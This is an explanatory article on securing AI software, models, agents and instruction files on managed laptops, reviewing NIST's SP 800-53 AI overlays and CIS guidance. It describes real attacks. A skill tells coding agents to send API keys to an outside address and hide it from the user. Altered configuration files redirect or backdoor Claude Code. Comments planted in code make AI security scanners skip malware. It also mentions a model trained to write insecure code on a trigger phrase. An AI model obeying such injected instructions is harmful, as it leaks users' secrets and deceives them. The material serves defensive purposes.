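# Security controls for AI software and models on managed devices

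## How AI software reaches a managed device

Security controls for AI software are the safeguards an organisation uses to control which AI programs, models and related files may be on its managed devices, and what they may do there. Managed devices, or endpoints, are laptops, desktops and phones whose settings and software an organisation controls centrally. Organisations have protected such devices for decades by working through published lists of safeguards, which were mostly written for ordinary programs that a person installs and then starts. AI has added other things to these devices, including model files of many gigabytes, programs that run commands chosen by a language model, and plain text files that those programs follow as instructions.

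### What an organisation can see and enforce

An organisation's basic control over a managed device comes from mobile device management (MDM), which also covers laptops. The IT department can use MDM to install applications, enforce settings such as disk encryption, wipe a lost phone, and collect an inventory of installed applications and their versions. The inventory usually lists only software that has an installer or an entry in the system's list of programs, so it often misses code libraries in project folders and model files in downloads folders.

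Endpoint detection and response (EDR) is software on the device that records processes, files and connections and flags or stops suspicious ones. If a word processor starts a command shell and the shell contacts an unfamiliar server, EDR logs the chain, with times and the user's name, and may kill the shell. EDR generally does not record the text that led a program to behave this way.

An allowlist is a list of the only software, publishers or servers that a device may use. With application allowlisting, the operating system checks each program against the list before the program starts. It may check the file's hash (a short fingerprint that changes if any byte of the file changes), the publisher's digital signature, or the folder the file is in. A hash rule allows only one exact version of a file, so it needs a new hash after every update. A publisher rule keeps working after updates, but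 it allows everything that publisher signs. Both kinds of rule mainly cover programs, so once the list permits a code editor or the Python interpreter, much of what runs inside them gets no separate check.

### Controls, catalogues and baselines

A control is a stated safeguard that an organisation implements and an assessor can check. A control catalogue is a published, numbered list of controls. One of the best known is SP 800-53, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It groups controls into families with two-letter codes, such as AC for access control and CM for configuration management, and attaches numbered enhancements to many controls.

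Under CM-11, NIST's control on user-installed software, an organisation sets a policy on what users may install, enforces it by some method, and monitors compliance at some interval. NIST lets the organisation choose the policy, the method and the interval. One employer could therefore meet CM-11 by having staff sign a rule and checking once a year, and another by removing everyone's right to install anything and scanning daily.

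NIST's discussion of the control, as it appears in Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *CM-11 User-installed Software*, gives examples of what the policy might permit or prohibit. Permitted installations may include updates, security patches and applications from an app store that the organisation has approved, while software "with unknown or suspect pedigrees" may be prohibited. Enforcement may be procedural or automated. The enhancement CM-11(3) covers automated enforcement and monitoring, and CM-7(5), in the same family, covers allowlisting under the name "allow-by-exception".

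Few organisations need every control in a catalogue, so NIST also publishes baselines, which are the sets of controls that systems of a given risk level start with. For US federal systems, NIST defines three security baselines, for low, moderate and high impact, and a separate privacy baseline that applies at every level. CM-11 is in all three security baselines, according to UpGuard's *CM-11*. The organisation then adjusts the baseline to its own circumstances, sometimes using an overlay, which Ross and Pillitteri of NIST describe as a way to customise baselines for particular communities, technologies and environments.

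### What AI adds to a device

Seven sorts of thing arrive with AI, some of them familiar and some not:

- AI applications include chat assistants, AI code editors and agents. An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses and carries out actions such as running commands or editing files. Claude Code, from Anthropic, and Codex, from OpenAI, are agents for programming.
- Model artefacts are the files that make up a model as its publisher distributes it. The largest hold the weights, the learned numbers that determine the model's output. Others hold the configuration, the tokenizer (which cuts text into the units the model processes), templates for prompts and sometimes code for loading the model.
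- Packages are bundles of reusable code. Developers fetch them from registries such as PyPI, for Python, and npm, for JavaScript, and each package may require others.
- An extension is an add-on for an editor, browser or agent, usually from a marketplace.
- An MCP server is a program that offers tools or data to an agent through the Model Context Protocol, a common interface for the purpose. It might let the agent search a company's ticket system. Some MCP servers run on the laptop and others elsewhere.
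- An instruction file is a text file, such as AGENTS.md, that an agent reads and follows as guidance. Skills, which describe how to do one kind of task, work in the same way.
- Built-in models come with the operating system or the browser, for jobs such as summarising text on the device. The user doesn't choose them separately, and they can arrive with an ordinary update.

Installing one software package tends to bring in others that it depends on. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) measured a reference collection of 48 open-source projects for building and running AI systems. The projects declare 4,664 direct dependencies. Tracing those to the packages behind them gives a total of 11,508 packages and about 392 million lines of code. The collection covers everything from gathering data to serving models, far more than a laptop would hold, but dependencies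 accumulate in the same way at a smaller scale.

### Four stages from publisher to laptop

Suppose a developer wants an agent to help with a web application. She installs the agent's extension in her editor, adds an MCP server for her company's ticket system, downloads a small model to try, and copies the team's code repository, which contains an AGENTS.md file, to her laptop. Each of these is published, distributed, installed and run, and different people control each stage.

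Publishing means making and releasing software, a model or an instruction file. For example, an agent's vendor builds and signs a new version, a volunteer releases a package, a laboratory uploads weights, or a colleague saves a new AGENTS.md to the repository. The publisher controls this stage. The device user's employer controls it only for what its own staff write. For everything else, it can do little more than choose its publishers and ask them for evidence of how they work.

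In distribution, a registry, marketplace, model hub or code host stores the files and makes them available for download. The service's operator decides who may upload under which name and which checks an upload must pass. The distributor may not be the publisher, and a familiar name on a listing is weaker evidence of the software's origin than it may seem. In autumn 2026, for example, an attacker got a malicious Claude Code extension into the marketplace of Cursor, an AI code editor (Arghire, *Malicious Claude Code Extension Served in Cursor Supply Chain Attack*, 2026).

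Installation, the stage that CM-11 addresses, puts the files on the laptop. The employer can supply the editor through device management, withhold administrator rights and block marketplaces it hasn't approved. But extensions, packages, model files and code repositories commonly go into the developer's own folders, where she needs no administrator rights, so she decides what to install unless the employer has set up specific controls for them. The agent may also choose and fetch a package she has never heard of when she tells it to fix a failing test. Automatic updates send new files through the first three stages again, so the extension on the disk in May may not be the one that the security team approved in March.

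Control is most divided while the agent is running. The operating system enforces the permissions of the user's account, the employer's settings may restrict the agent, EDR records what happens, and the user can approve or refuse commands when the agent asks. But the agent's next action also depends on the text it has read and on the model behind it, which for many coding agents runs on the vendor's servers. The vendor can change that model without sending anything to the laptop. Cesarano and Monperrus cite a benchmark that asked GPT-4 to identify prime numbers. Its accuracy fell from 84% to 51% in three months, and users could not return to the earlier version. The example is old, and such a narrow test may be a poor guide to the model's ability, but it shows that a program's behaviour can change considerably while every file on the device stays the same.

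### How this differs from ordinary software

An analyst can work out what an ordinary program does by inspecting it, though this may be slow, because the program's logic is in the file. Cesarano and Monperrus call such files symbolic artefacts and include scripts, container images and prompt templates among them. They class model weights separately as trained artefacts, whose behaviour nobody can infer from inspection alone. If someone has trained a model to write insecure code whenever a certain phrase appears, the weights file contains no readable instruction to do so.

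Hashes and signatures let the developer confirm that her copy matches what the publisher released, but she can't use them to predict what the model will do with a given prompt. They also can't confirm that the weights came from the training process the publisher describes because, as the two researchers point out, nobody can repeat the training and get the same file bit for bit. She can test the model's behavior, but only on the inputs she thinks of.

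AI agents also differ from ordinary software in how they handle text. A misleading text file could always fool a person, but a program would normally just display it. An agent uses text to decide what to do, and the user's request, the project's instruction file and a web page all reach the model as text. Attackers exploit this through prompt injection, which means placing text in material an AI reads so that the AI follows their instructions. A scanner that looks for malicious code can miss this text because it may contain no code.

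Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra (2026), in *Beyond source code*, give several examples from VirusTotal, Google's service for checking files with many antivirus engines. They sort the files that influence coding agents by function: some execute commands, some instruct the agent, some connect it to tools and servers, and some extend the editor or browser. One of the instructing files, a skill, directed agents to send API keys (the secret strings that give access to paid services) to an outside address. It described the job as "maintenance" and advised the model not to mention it to the user. No engine had detected the skill in its nearly two months on VirusTotal. Two of the connecting files changed the address to which Claude Code sends its requests, so that prompts and source code would go to a third party's server while the agent seemed to work normally.

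Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra work for Google, and their article promotes a Google scanner that uses AI to judge what a file is for. Their claim that traditional tools are "effectively blind" to such files needs some discounting. A clean VirusTotal result means only that the engines there found nothing in the file, and EDR on a laptop might still detect the theft as it happened. Still, the article gives specific files and the mechanism is simple, so the problem is worth taking seriously without waiting for a neutral party to confirm it.

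The effect of such text depends on what the agent can access. By default, an agent usually acts with its user's permissions. If the developer can read a database password, change the team's code and open customer records, then in general any command the agent runs can too. Ordinary programs also run with the user's permissions. The new risk is that an outsider may be able to direct how those permissions are used by writing text that the agent reads. This is also hard for defenders to spot, because EDR will show the developer's own account running the developer's usual tools, as it would on a normal working day. Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra recommend giving coding agents the least access to local files and outside services that their work requires.

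### Google's warning of September 2026

Attackers already use this path. On 8 September 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG), Google's team for tracking attackers, warned that AI coding tools had become a prime target. The warning appeared in the "From Prompting to Autonomy" edition of its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*. *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* (Coker, 2026) reports two of GTIG's reasons. The spread of language models has created a large amount of new open-source material to attack, including MCP servers. AI assistants have also sped up programming, and GTIG thinks developers probably now look less closely at the packages they use.

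In the main case, a criminal group that Google tracks as UNC6780 and others call TeamPCP compromised software on PyPI, npm and Docker Hub (a registry for packaged applications). The group used a credential-stealing program named Dustmaker. According to Coker, Dustmaker took access tokens from the memory of GitHub Actions runners, the machines on which many projects build and release their code. The group could use those tokens to publish compromised versions of packages that passed automated trust checks. Because the attack targeted the publishing process, a developer who checked where a package came from could have found nothing wrong.

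Dustmaker also targeted AI coding assistants. It hid files in the project folders that assistants use, created commands that ran automatically at startup or during a build, and used malicious configuration files to get assistants to run its scripts, as Mitchell reported in *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (2026). The group also used prompt injection against defenders. It placed text in the comments of its JavaScript code, which a computer ignores when it runs the program, to make AI-based security scanners fail or skip the malicious part.

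These methods were recent. GTIG told Lakshmanan (*Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours*, 2026) that the group's previous stealer, Sandclock, used in March and April 2026, had no techniques aimed at AI tools. Dustmaker came into use in April.

The case is limited as evidence about managed laptops. GTIG also told Lakshmanan that Dustmaker runs on several operating systems but is optimised for the automated systems that build and release software. Those systems are mostly servers, and laptops are exposed later, when developers install what the servers have published.

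Some thieves who used to collect saved browser data now also take the configuration files of coding assistants, which may hold API keys in plain text. Mitchell adds that average underground prices for AI-related accounts had more than doubled during the year. According to Bureau of AI's *Suspected North Korean hackers rigged victims' Anthropic Claude Code*, the hackers broke into cryptocurrency organisations in North America and Europe and changed Claude Code's configuration files in the victims' internal code repositories so that the agent downloaded a backdoor. An allowlist of outside marketplaces would not have stopped the altered files, because they came from the employer's own repository.

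## NIST's control catalogue and its AI overlays

NIST has been working since 2025 on overlays that adapt SP 800-53 to AI systems. By early December 2026 it had published a concept paper and an outline of one overlay, for predictive AI, which uses past data to forecast things such as machine failures. It had published no overlay for chat assistants or coding agents, so an employer whose laptops run these tools has to start from the general catalogue and work out for itself what AI changes.

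The overlays will be optional. NIST calls them a starting point and says organisations can use as many or as few of the suggestions as they want. The overlays still matter because many organisations already use SP 800-53 and will probably look there first for advice on AI.

### How NIST builds an overlay

An overlay can add, change or remove controls in a baseline. It can also set a control's parameters, the values NIST normally leaves to the organisation, such as how often to check for unapproved software under CM-11. The slides for NIST's *Cyber AI Profile Workshop* (2026), held on 14 January, mention existing overlays for industrial equipment, high-performance computing and US national security systems.

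To choose controls for AI, NIST starts with a use case and the attacks that threaten it. It takes the attacks from the taxonomy in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), which gives each kind of attack a code. NIST then matches the attacks to controls that could prevent them or limit the damage. In a poisoning attack, for example, someone tampers with the training data or the model itself. NIST matches poisoning to AC-06, least privilege, because an attacker who takes over an account with few rights can tamper with less.

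The next step is to decide which controls the organisation already has. In an annotated outline for the January workshop, NIST (2026) assumed that the AI system was of moderate impact, meaning that a breach could do serious but not catastrophic harm, and that the organisation had implemented the whole moderate baseline. NIST then tailors controls to the use case, which may mean changing the requirement, filling in a parameter, or adding to the discussion (the explanatory text for each control).

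This method keeps an overlay short, but organizations cannot use it alone. An overlay may contain an enhancement without the control it builds on, because NIST assumes that control is already in place. A small company that adopted only the overlay could have detailed rules for its models but no rule about who may install software.

NIST said in the outline that it would revisit the baseline assumption, and it seems to have done so. The 5 May slides for NIST's *Cyber AI Profile COI Working Sessions* (2026) no longer name the moderate baseline. NIST now assumes only that the organisation has a security programme, knows SP 800-53, and has chosen and implemented controls for its ordinary IT. More organisations can meet that assumption, but it gives much less information about which controls they have.

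### Five use cases and five reports

NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* describes five situations that the overlays should cover. COSAiS, the project's original name, stands for Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems. The first two use cases cover generative AI (which produces text, images and other content) and predictive AI. Another covers a single AI agent, and a fourth covers several agents working together. The fifth is for organisations that develop AI.

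NIST plans to publish the results as five Interagency Reports (IRs), in this order:

- IR 8605 will explain the overlays and the method behind them.
- IR 8605A will cover predictive AI.
- IR 8605B will cover generative AI.
- IR 8605C will give controls for AI developers.
- IR 8605D will cover agents, both single and multiple.

This order is unfortunate for employers that manage laptops. Volume B covers chat assistants, but coding agents aren't covered until volume D, the last in the series. Volume C is more relevant to the companies that make these products than to the employers that install them.

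The outline covers only volume A, and neither of its two examples resembles AI use on a developer's laptop. In one, a company uses sensor data to predict when equipment will fail. In the other, a company screens job applicants by predicting from their CVs how well they would do. In both, the model can be hosted on the organisation's own premises or in a supplier's cloud.

### What the January outline adds

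NIST worked through eleven controls and enhancements in the outline to show the level of detail it had in mind. Five of them are in the moderate baseline. All eleven get new discussion text, and RA-05 also gets a parameter, but the requirements don't change. An assessor would therefore check the same requirements as before, with more explanation of how they apply to AI.

AC-06 requires an organisation to give users and programs only the access they need. NIST's new discussion of the control applies this to "non-human identities", including AI agents. It suggests giving training pipelines, model services and monitoring agents their own identities, and restricting service accounts to particular datasets, model artefacts and computing resources. This guidance is the easiest in the outline to apply to a laptop. An employer that followed it would give a coding agent its own account with narrower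 access, instead of letting it use the developer's, and the logs would then show whether the agent or the developer had acted.

CM-02 requires a baseline configuration, which is a documented and agreed description of a system's components and settings. This is separate from the baselines of controls. NIST points out that ordinary configurations may omit machine learning libraries, model architectures and some computing environments. It asks organisations to include the AI software, the data and pipeline settings, and the files that configure the model.

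That would be useful on a laptop, where a changed configuration file can redirect an agent's traffic. But NIST applies the CM-02 text only to the training and maintenance phases, and an employer that downloads a finished model and runs it is mostly in the deployment phase. CM-02 itself still applies to the laptop, and later updates could count as maintenance, but NIST's advice to record the model's own configuration doesn't clearly cover the model's initial installation. The omission may be an oversight in an early draft. NIST marked CM-04, on analysing the impact of changes, as continuous, and warns there that minor configuration changes can significantly alter how a model behaves.

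RA-05 covers vulnerability scanning. NIST fills in the control's parameter by asking for scans when the system is deployed, after significant changes to the model or pipeline, and at intervals that the organisation sets according to risk. In the discussion, NIST asks organisations to adapt their scanning tools to machine learning frameworks, fast-changing specialised libraries and model artefacts. Scanners handle libraries fairly well because they can compare version numbers with lists of known flaws. Weights are harder to scan because nobody can find a hidden behaviour by reading them. If a vendor hosts the model and changes it without telling the employer, the employer also won't know that a new scan is due.

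SI-03(08), an enhancement to the malicious code control, covers detecting unauthorised commands. NIST asks that software check the data it takes in for system commands, much as existing tools check for SQL injection, an attack that hides database commands in text entered into a web form. NIST says even a command that can't run deserves attention, because the attacker may use the response to refine the attack.

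This is the worked example closest to prompt injection, but the two are not very similar. SQL has a fixed grammar, so a filter can look for specific patterns. The key-stealing skill that Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra found was written in ordinary English, so a filter for system commands could easily miss it. However, NIST wrote this text for systems that score CVs and sensor readings. Such systems don't normally carry out instructions in their input.

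Two more of the eleven are relevant to laptops. For SI-04(02), on automated monitoring, NIST assumes that the organisation has tools "to analyze all IT-related activity". EDR on a laptop doesn't do that, because it generally misses the text behind an agent's actions. SA-11(02), on threat modelling, is more helpful because NIST expects the same standard of analysis whether the organisation builds the AI system or buys it. This gives a buyer grounds for asking the vendor how the analysis was done.

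Beyond these, NIST named 48 further controls and enhancements as candidates, without any AI text. They include three that matter a good deal for downloaded models:

- SI-07 requires checks for unauthorised changes to software, firmware and information.
- SR-04 requires records of provenance, meaning where a component came from and who has handled it.
- SR-11 requires measures against counterfeit components.

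The outline therefore shows that NIST thinks provenance may be relevant to AI, but it does not specify what a provenance record for a set of weights should contain. Developers of model signing (covered below) have had to decide that without help from the overlay.

### The endpoint controls that the outline leaves out

Five controls in SP 800-53 deal directly with what gets onto a device and may run there, and NIST included none of them among either the eleven examples or the 48 candidates. Most are already in the moderate baseline, which NIST sets out in a companion document, SP 800-53B. (NIST's newer documents add a zero to single-digit numbers, so CM-07 and CM-7 are the same control.)

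| Control | What it asks of the organisation | In the moderate baseline? |
|---|---|---|
| CM-07, Least Functionality | Switch off functions that the system doesn't need | Yes, including the allowlisting enhancement, CM-07(05) |
| CM-08, System Component Inventory | Keep an accurate inventory of the system's components | Yes |
| CM-11, User-Installed Software | Set, enforce and monitor a policy on what users may install | Yes |
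| CM-14, Signed Components | Block chosen components unless they carry a signature from an approved source | No |
| SC-18, Mobile Code | Decide which code may arrive over a network and run without a separate installation, and control its use | Yes |

The baseline assumption could be part of the reason four of the five are missing, but not all of it. If every organisation already controls user-installed software, NIST has no need to select CM-11 again. But NIST still wrote AI guidance for AC-06, CM-02, CM-04, RA-05 and SI-04(02), which are in the same baseline.

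The use cases probably explain more. A system for predicting equipment failures usually runs on servers managed by administrators, where few people install software themselves. The 48 candidates include automatic voltage controls and alarms for the physical environment, which suit a server room much better than a laptop. An overlay for coding agents could well list different controls.

NIST also says that its list is incomplete. It asked readers to point out gaps and to propose controls that SP 800-53 lacks. So the fact that CM-11 is missing from the outline doesn't show that NIST has overlooked user-installed AI software, or that it will leave the control out of the finished overlays.

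Employers currently lack guidance on applying the four baseline controls to AI. This matters for CM-08 because NIST lets each organisation decide how detailed its inventory needs to be. A list of installed applications might satisfy an assessor while omitting every model file, editor extension and MCP server on the laptop. An inventory that included them would also meet the control. NIST could use an overlay to specify the level of detail it intends.

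CM-14 is in neither the moderate baseline nor the outline, so a company could implement everything in both and still have no rule that blocks unsigned components. SI-07, which is in the baseline, would give the company some protection because it covers unauthorised changes. But a check for changes starts from a copy that the company already trusts, whereas a signature can help it decide whether to trust a new one.

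All of this depends on NIST's January assumption that the overlay starts from the moderate baseline. The May slides suggest NIST has dropped that starting point. If it has, the baseline would no longer supply CM-07, CM-08, CM-11 and SC-18, so NIST would have to name them in the overlay or expect each organisation to have chosen them already.

### The timetable so far

The drafts are late. NIST first aimed to release one for public comment early in the US government's 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025. In the January outline, it moved the date for IR 8605 and IR 8605A to the third quarter of that fiscal year, April to June 2026. NIST planned to release the other volumes during 2026 and 2027, finishing the series in 2027 if it had the resources.

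On 5 May, about five weeks into that quarter, NIST's slides showed that both reports were still being drafted. At the end of May, the publications list of NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2025) contained only the 2025 attack taxonomy. NIST updated the main project page on 20 October, after the fiscal year had ended. The page had the January outline for download but no draft report, and it still listed none on 2 December.

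NIST has given no reason on that page. Possible causes are the large amount of feedback it received and the ongoing revision of the attack taxonomy on which the first overlay is based. Volume D is unlikely to arrive soon if NIST keeps to its planned order.

### Why NIST now writes "SI"

The October update announced that COSAiS had been renamed COSIS, Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems. The project page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, attributes the change to an executive order of 29 September 2026, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence", which directs US executive departments and agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". NIST hasn't changed documents it had already issued, so the outline on the renamed page still uses "AI" throughout.

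NIST has changed its wording but kept the same five use cases. It now uses the term "superintelligence" broadly enough to include a program that sorts CVs, while most writing on the subject uses it to mean a system far more capable than any human.

The new abbreviation is confusing because SP 800-53 already uses SI as the code for its System and Information Integrity family. SI-07, for example, is a control on the integrity of software and information, and it applies even to systems without AI. Anyone searching NIST's site for guidance also needs to try both the old and new terms, since its documents switched from one to the other in October 2026.

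### Other NIST documents on supply chains and agents

Three other NIST publications cover some of what the overlays leave out. The broadest is IR 8596, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), now renamed the Cyber SI Profile. It applies NIST's Cybersecurity Framework to AI. The framework lists outcomes that a security programme should achieve, such as managing the identities of users and devices, and is less specific than SP 800-53. For each outcome, the profile gives a proposed priority from 1 to 3 and notes what AI changes, with separate entries for securing AI systems, using AI in defence, and resisting attackers who use AI.

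The first of these areas covers AI systems and the supply chains, data and infrastructure behind them. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the draft includes AI considerations for every item in the framework, including supply chain security. An employer can use such a profile to decide that knowing the origin of its models is a high priority, but it would still need controls to act on that decision. NIST intends the overlays to provide those controls.

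SP 800-218A, *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models*, covers the publisher's part of the supply chain. It identifies the model artefacts that are critical for security and good practices for securing them. NIST proposes to map SP 800-53 controls to these artefacts and practices as part of its work for AI developers (IR 8605C). An employer that only installs other people's models can't carry out most development practices itself, but it can ask suppliers whether they do.

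The Cyber AI Profile's coverage of agents is still changing. Commenters on the December 2025 draft asked for more on agents, and in May NIST said it could write a separate section on them, add them to every outcome in the framework, or revise only the outcomes where they matter most.

NIST illustrated the second option with a slide showing a sample entry on identities and credentials. Agents would have unique, traceable credentials and tightly limited access to data, models and tools. Organisations would keep secrets in approved vaults, and out of code, prompts and configuration files. Keeping them out of configuration files would help prevent the theft of keys from coding assistants. In mid-November the project page, NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, still gave the profile's status as "Reviewing Comments".

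The newest of the three is SP 2400-102, a draft taxonomy of attacks that NIST released on 9 November 2026. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026) keeps the title of the 2025 taxonomy and again classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and by the stage of the system's life at which they happen. In its announcement, NIST (2026) said the draft focuses on attacks against agents and ways to mitigate them. The draft includes a new index of agent attacks so that other documents can refer to each one precisely. NIST is taking comments until 18 December.

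NIST develops its overlays by starting with a list of attacks and looking for controls to match. The taxonomy doesn't include instructions for securing a laptop, but a better list of agent attacks should lead to a better agent overlay. NIST will presumably also want to check the attack references in the January outline against the new edition, because they use the 2025 codes.

NIST has other material to draw on for volume D. In January, its Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked the public about the security of agents, including where existing cybersecurity methods might fall short. NIST says the more than 500 responses will inform the agent overlay. In another project, NIST is studying how access systems can tell an agent from a person and link the agent's actions to whoever delegated them. NIST also expects to update its incident response guidance, according to the announcement of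 its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026).

### Old controls or new ones

For its AI overlays, NIST chose to extend its existing control catalogue, SP 800-53, instead of writing a new one. It told the January workshop that the controls for AI systems "will largely be similar to those required for any type of software". It reasoned that AI runs on ordinary computers and networks, so its security depends heavily on theirs. Extending the catalogue is also practical, because many organisations have staff who know it and assessors can keep using SP 800-53A, NIST's guide to testing whether controls work.

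Security teams had asked for something like these overlays. NIST reported hearing that chief information security officers already had full workloads, and that the community wanted it to build on existing frameworks and point out what was new. The attacks on coding tools give some support to this approach. Stolen tokens, plain-text keys and accounts with too much access were problems long before AI, and the old controls against them still work if organisations apply them.

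In a blog post after the workshop, NIST reported that participants thought agents might need special consideration in all three areas of the Cyber AI Profile. According to NIST's slides, some threats to agents overlap with those to traditional software, while others come from connecting a model's output to software tools. Prompt injection is the clearest example of the second kind. Least privilege limits the damage a hijacked agent can do, but it doesn't help the agent recognise injected instructions in a web page.

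Participants also worried that technology would soon overtake detailed guidance, so they asked NIST not to make the profile too specific. Yet they also wanted resources for implementation, especially for smaller organisations. *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026) lists the profile's stability over time and ideas for specific guidance among the main themes, along with governance and the ways AI opens systems to attack. The two requests are hard to satisfy in one document. NIST's answer is to put general outcomes in the profile and detail in the overlays. This is reasonable, but the overlays are already late and will go out of date faster than the profile.

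NIST also asked the workshop whether the moderate baseline captures the risks of AI systems, and where relying on an established baseline might "miss emergent AI risks". Another concern was how to handle AI's non-deterministic nature, meaning that the same input can produce different results. This is a problem for any control catalogue, because seeing an agent refuse a malicious instruction once gives an assessor only weak evidence that it will refuse the same instruction again.

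In June, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof that it said supports moving AI security to continuous monitoring and updating. The proof extends to AI the logic of Kurt Gödel, whose incompleteness theorems set limits on what formal systems can prove. If NIST is right about the proof's implications, passing an assessment once should count for less with AI than with ordinary software. This would not necessarily require new controls, because SP 800-53 already has one for continuous monitoring, CA-07, which is among the 48 candidates in the outline.

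Most of these objections are reasons to add to SP 800-53 rather than replace it. NIST can add new controls within an overlay, and it has asked for suggestions. It also asked the workshop a harder question: whether new material should go only in the overlay, in the catalogue itself or in companion documents. An overlay is easier to revise, and organisations with no AI don't have to read it. But an organisation will think of using an overlay only if it knows it has an AI system, and participants in NIST's 2025 working sessions said they had trouble identifying where AI was embedded in their products. This problem is common on managed laptops, because a browser update can include a model and an editor extension can include an agent. In such cases, a short addition to CM-08 or CM-11 might reach more employers than a whole volume on agents.

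## Other catalogues: CIS, the Cloud Security Alliance and ETSI

While NIST was drafting its overlays, three other bodies published AI guidance that an employer can already use. The Center for Internet Security (CIS), a US nonprofit, wrote guides to applying its existing controls to AI. The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), also a nonprofit, added AI controls to its cloud services catalogue. ETSI, a European standards body, wrote a separate set of security requirements for AI. Of the three, the CIS guides deal most directly with AI that runs on a user's own device.

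### The CIS guides and workbook

In *CIS Controls v8.1.2*, the Center for Internet Security (CIS) lists 18 controls, each divided into numbered safeguards. Every safeguard belongs to one or more of three implementation groups. IG1 is the starting set, IG2 adds to it, and IG3 includes every safeguard. Under Control 2, which covers software, a company in IG1 has three safeguards to implement and a company in IG3 has seven. The safeguards are often more specific than NIST's controls. For example, CIS states what each entry in a software inventory must contain, while NIST largely leaves this to the organisation.

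Not all experts agreed that AI needed its own guidance. In March 2025, ETSI's *Critical Security Controls for Effective Cyber Defence; Artificial Intelligence Sector* (2025) reported a consensus that the existing controls apply to AI "in their present form". ETSI reasoned that AI systems function like any other networked computers. A year later, CIS was more cautious, saying that many safeguards carry over directly but that companies have to rethink how they implement them. The two positions are fairly close. A laptop with a coding agent still needs an inventory, secure settings and logs, as ETSI says, but ETSI gave no advice on what these should contain.

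CIS published three guides on 20 April 2026. It wrote them with two security companies, Astrix Security and Cequence Security, according to the Center for Internet Security's *CIS, Astrix, and Cequence Release New AI Security Companion Guides* (2026). Each guide covers one layer of an AI system:

- The *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models Companion Guide* (2026) covers models that mainly produce text. Its subjects include prompt injection, leaks of sensitive data and the origin of models.
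- The *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Agents Companion Guide* (2026) covers software that plans and acts, including the tools it may use and the actions that need a person's approval.
- The *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Companion Guide* (2026) covers the connection between agents and their tools, including how to authorise and record each request.

According to Sander (2026), in *Securing LLMs, AI Agents, and MCP*, each guide goes through the 18 controls and explains how the safeguards apply when a system's behaviour isn't deterministic. In *Applying the CIS Controls to Real‑World AI Environments*, the Center for Internet Security (CIS) promises "full coverage without duplication or gaps between layers". This describes how CIS divided up the work and doesn't measure how many attacks the guides would stop.

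On 27 July, CIS added a spreadsheet, the *CIS Controls v8.1.2 AI Security Guidance Workbook* (2026). It covers knowing and governing AI assets, securing software and its supply chain, and protecting data. A team can filter the safeguards by function or asset type, assign owners and track progress across models, agents and MCP components.

### Software inventory

Safeguard 2.1 requires an inventory of all licensed software installed on the company's devices. Each entry must include the title, publisher, date of installation or first use, and business purpose. Where appropriate, it should also include the version, web address or app store, and deployment method. CIS asks companies to review the inventory at least twice a year.

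For AI, Sander recommends starting with an inventory of models, agents, MCP clients and servers, and the credentials that connect them. (An MCP client is the part of an AI application that contacts an MCP server.) The Center for Internet Security's *Securing the AI Ecosystem Begins at the Model Layer* adds that companies should treat models like software artefacts, with fixed versions, registries, integrity checks and rules for retirement.

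Suppose the developer from the earlier example has an agent, a small downloaded model and an MCP server for the ticket system. The original fields suit the model, which has a publisher, a version and a web address. They are less suited to the server's access token, because a security team would mainly want to know what the token gives access to and when it expires, and Safeguard 2.1 requires neither detail.

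Checking twice a year is also too infrequent for an MCP server, which can change the tools it offers after approval. The Center for Internet Security's *Securing the Integration Protocol* addresses this with capability baselines. The company records which tools a server offered when it was approved, watches for changes, and blocks new tools until someone has reviewed them. This adds to the original safeguard by covering what the software can do as well as which software is present.

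These items can be hard to find. CIS notes that the best commercial inventory tools check for hundreds of common programs and use standardised application names, but a downloaded model file may not have such a name.

Safeguards 2.5 to 2.7, on allowlisting, have a similar problem. They restrict which programs, code libraries and scripts may run. The safeguard on scripts gives .py files as an example, so it would apply to Python code that comes with a model, but CIS requires it only in IG3. An AGENTS.md file is not a program, library or script in the usual sense, so a company that followed the original wording exactly could block every unapproved script and still let an agent follow instructions in an unapproved text file.

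### Secure configuration

Safeguard 4.1 requires a documented process for configuring devices and software securely. The company must review it every year and after significant changes. CIS explains that default settings usually favour ease of use over security, and that even good settings degrade as people install updates and make small adjustments.

Sander applies this to system prompts, the standing instructions that an AI product gives its model before the user's request. He calls them "configuration, not content" and wants companies to control changes to them as they would to any other configuration. For MCP, CIS extends the idea to the tools, data sources and prompts that a server offers. It asks companies to treat these as highly sensitive configuration, record their versions and review changes.

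This is probably the most useful of the AI readings, because it gives security teams a familiar way to handle text that affects an agent's behaviour. By the same logic, a change to AGENTS.md should need a second person's approval before it reaches colleagues' laptops. That rule might have caught the changes that suspected North Korean hackers made to Claude Code configuration files in their victims' own repositories, unless the hackers could also approve changes.

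But an employer can only control changes to text it holds. A vendor can revise an agent's built-in system prompt as freely as it can change a hosted model, and CIS lists "silent provider updates" as one cause of changes in a model's behaviour. The employer's configuration process won't detect these updates.

### Audit logs

CIS covers audit logs in Control 8. It defines log data as computer-generated records of events, such as logs from operating systems, applications, firewalls and anti-malware tools. For agents, CIS's *Securing Agents and Autonomous Behavior* calls for a trace of each action and full auditability.

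*CIS MCP Security Guide* (Dasher, 2026) lists what a company needs to find out after an incident: which agent acted, which system and tool it used, what data it requested, whose identity or token it used, and what it did. An ordinary laptop log often can't show even which agent acted, because the agent uses the developer's account.

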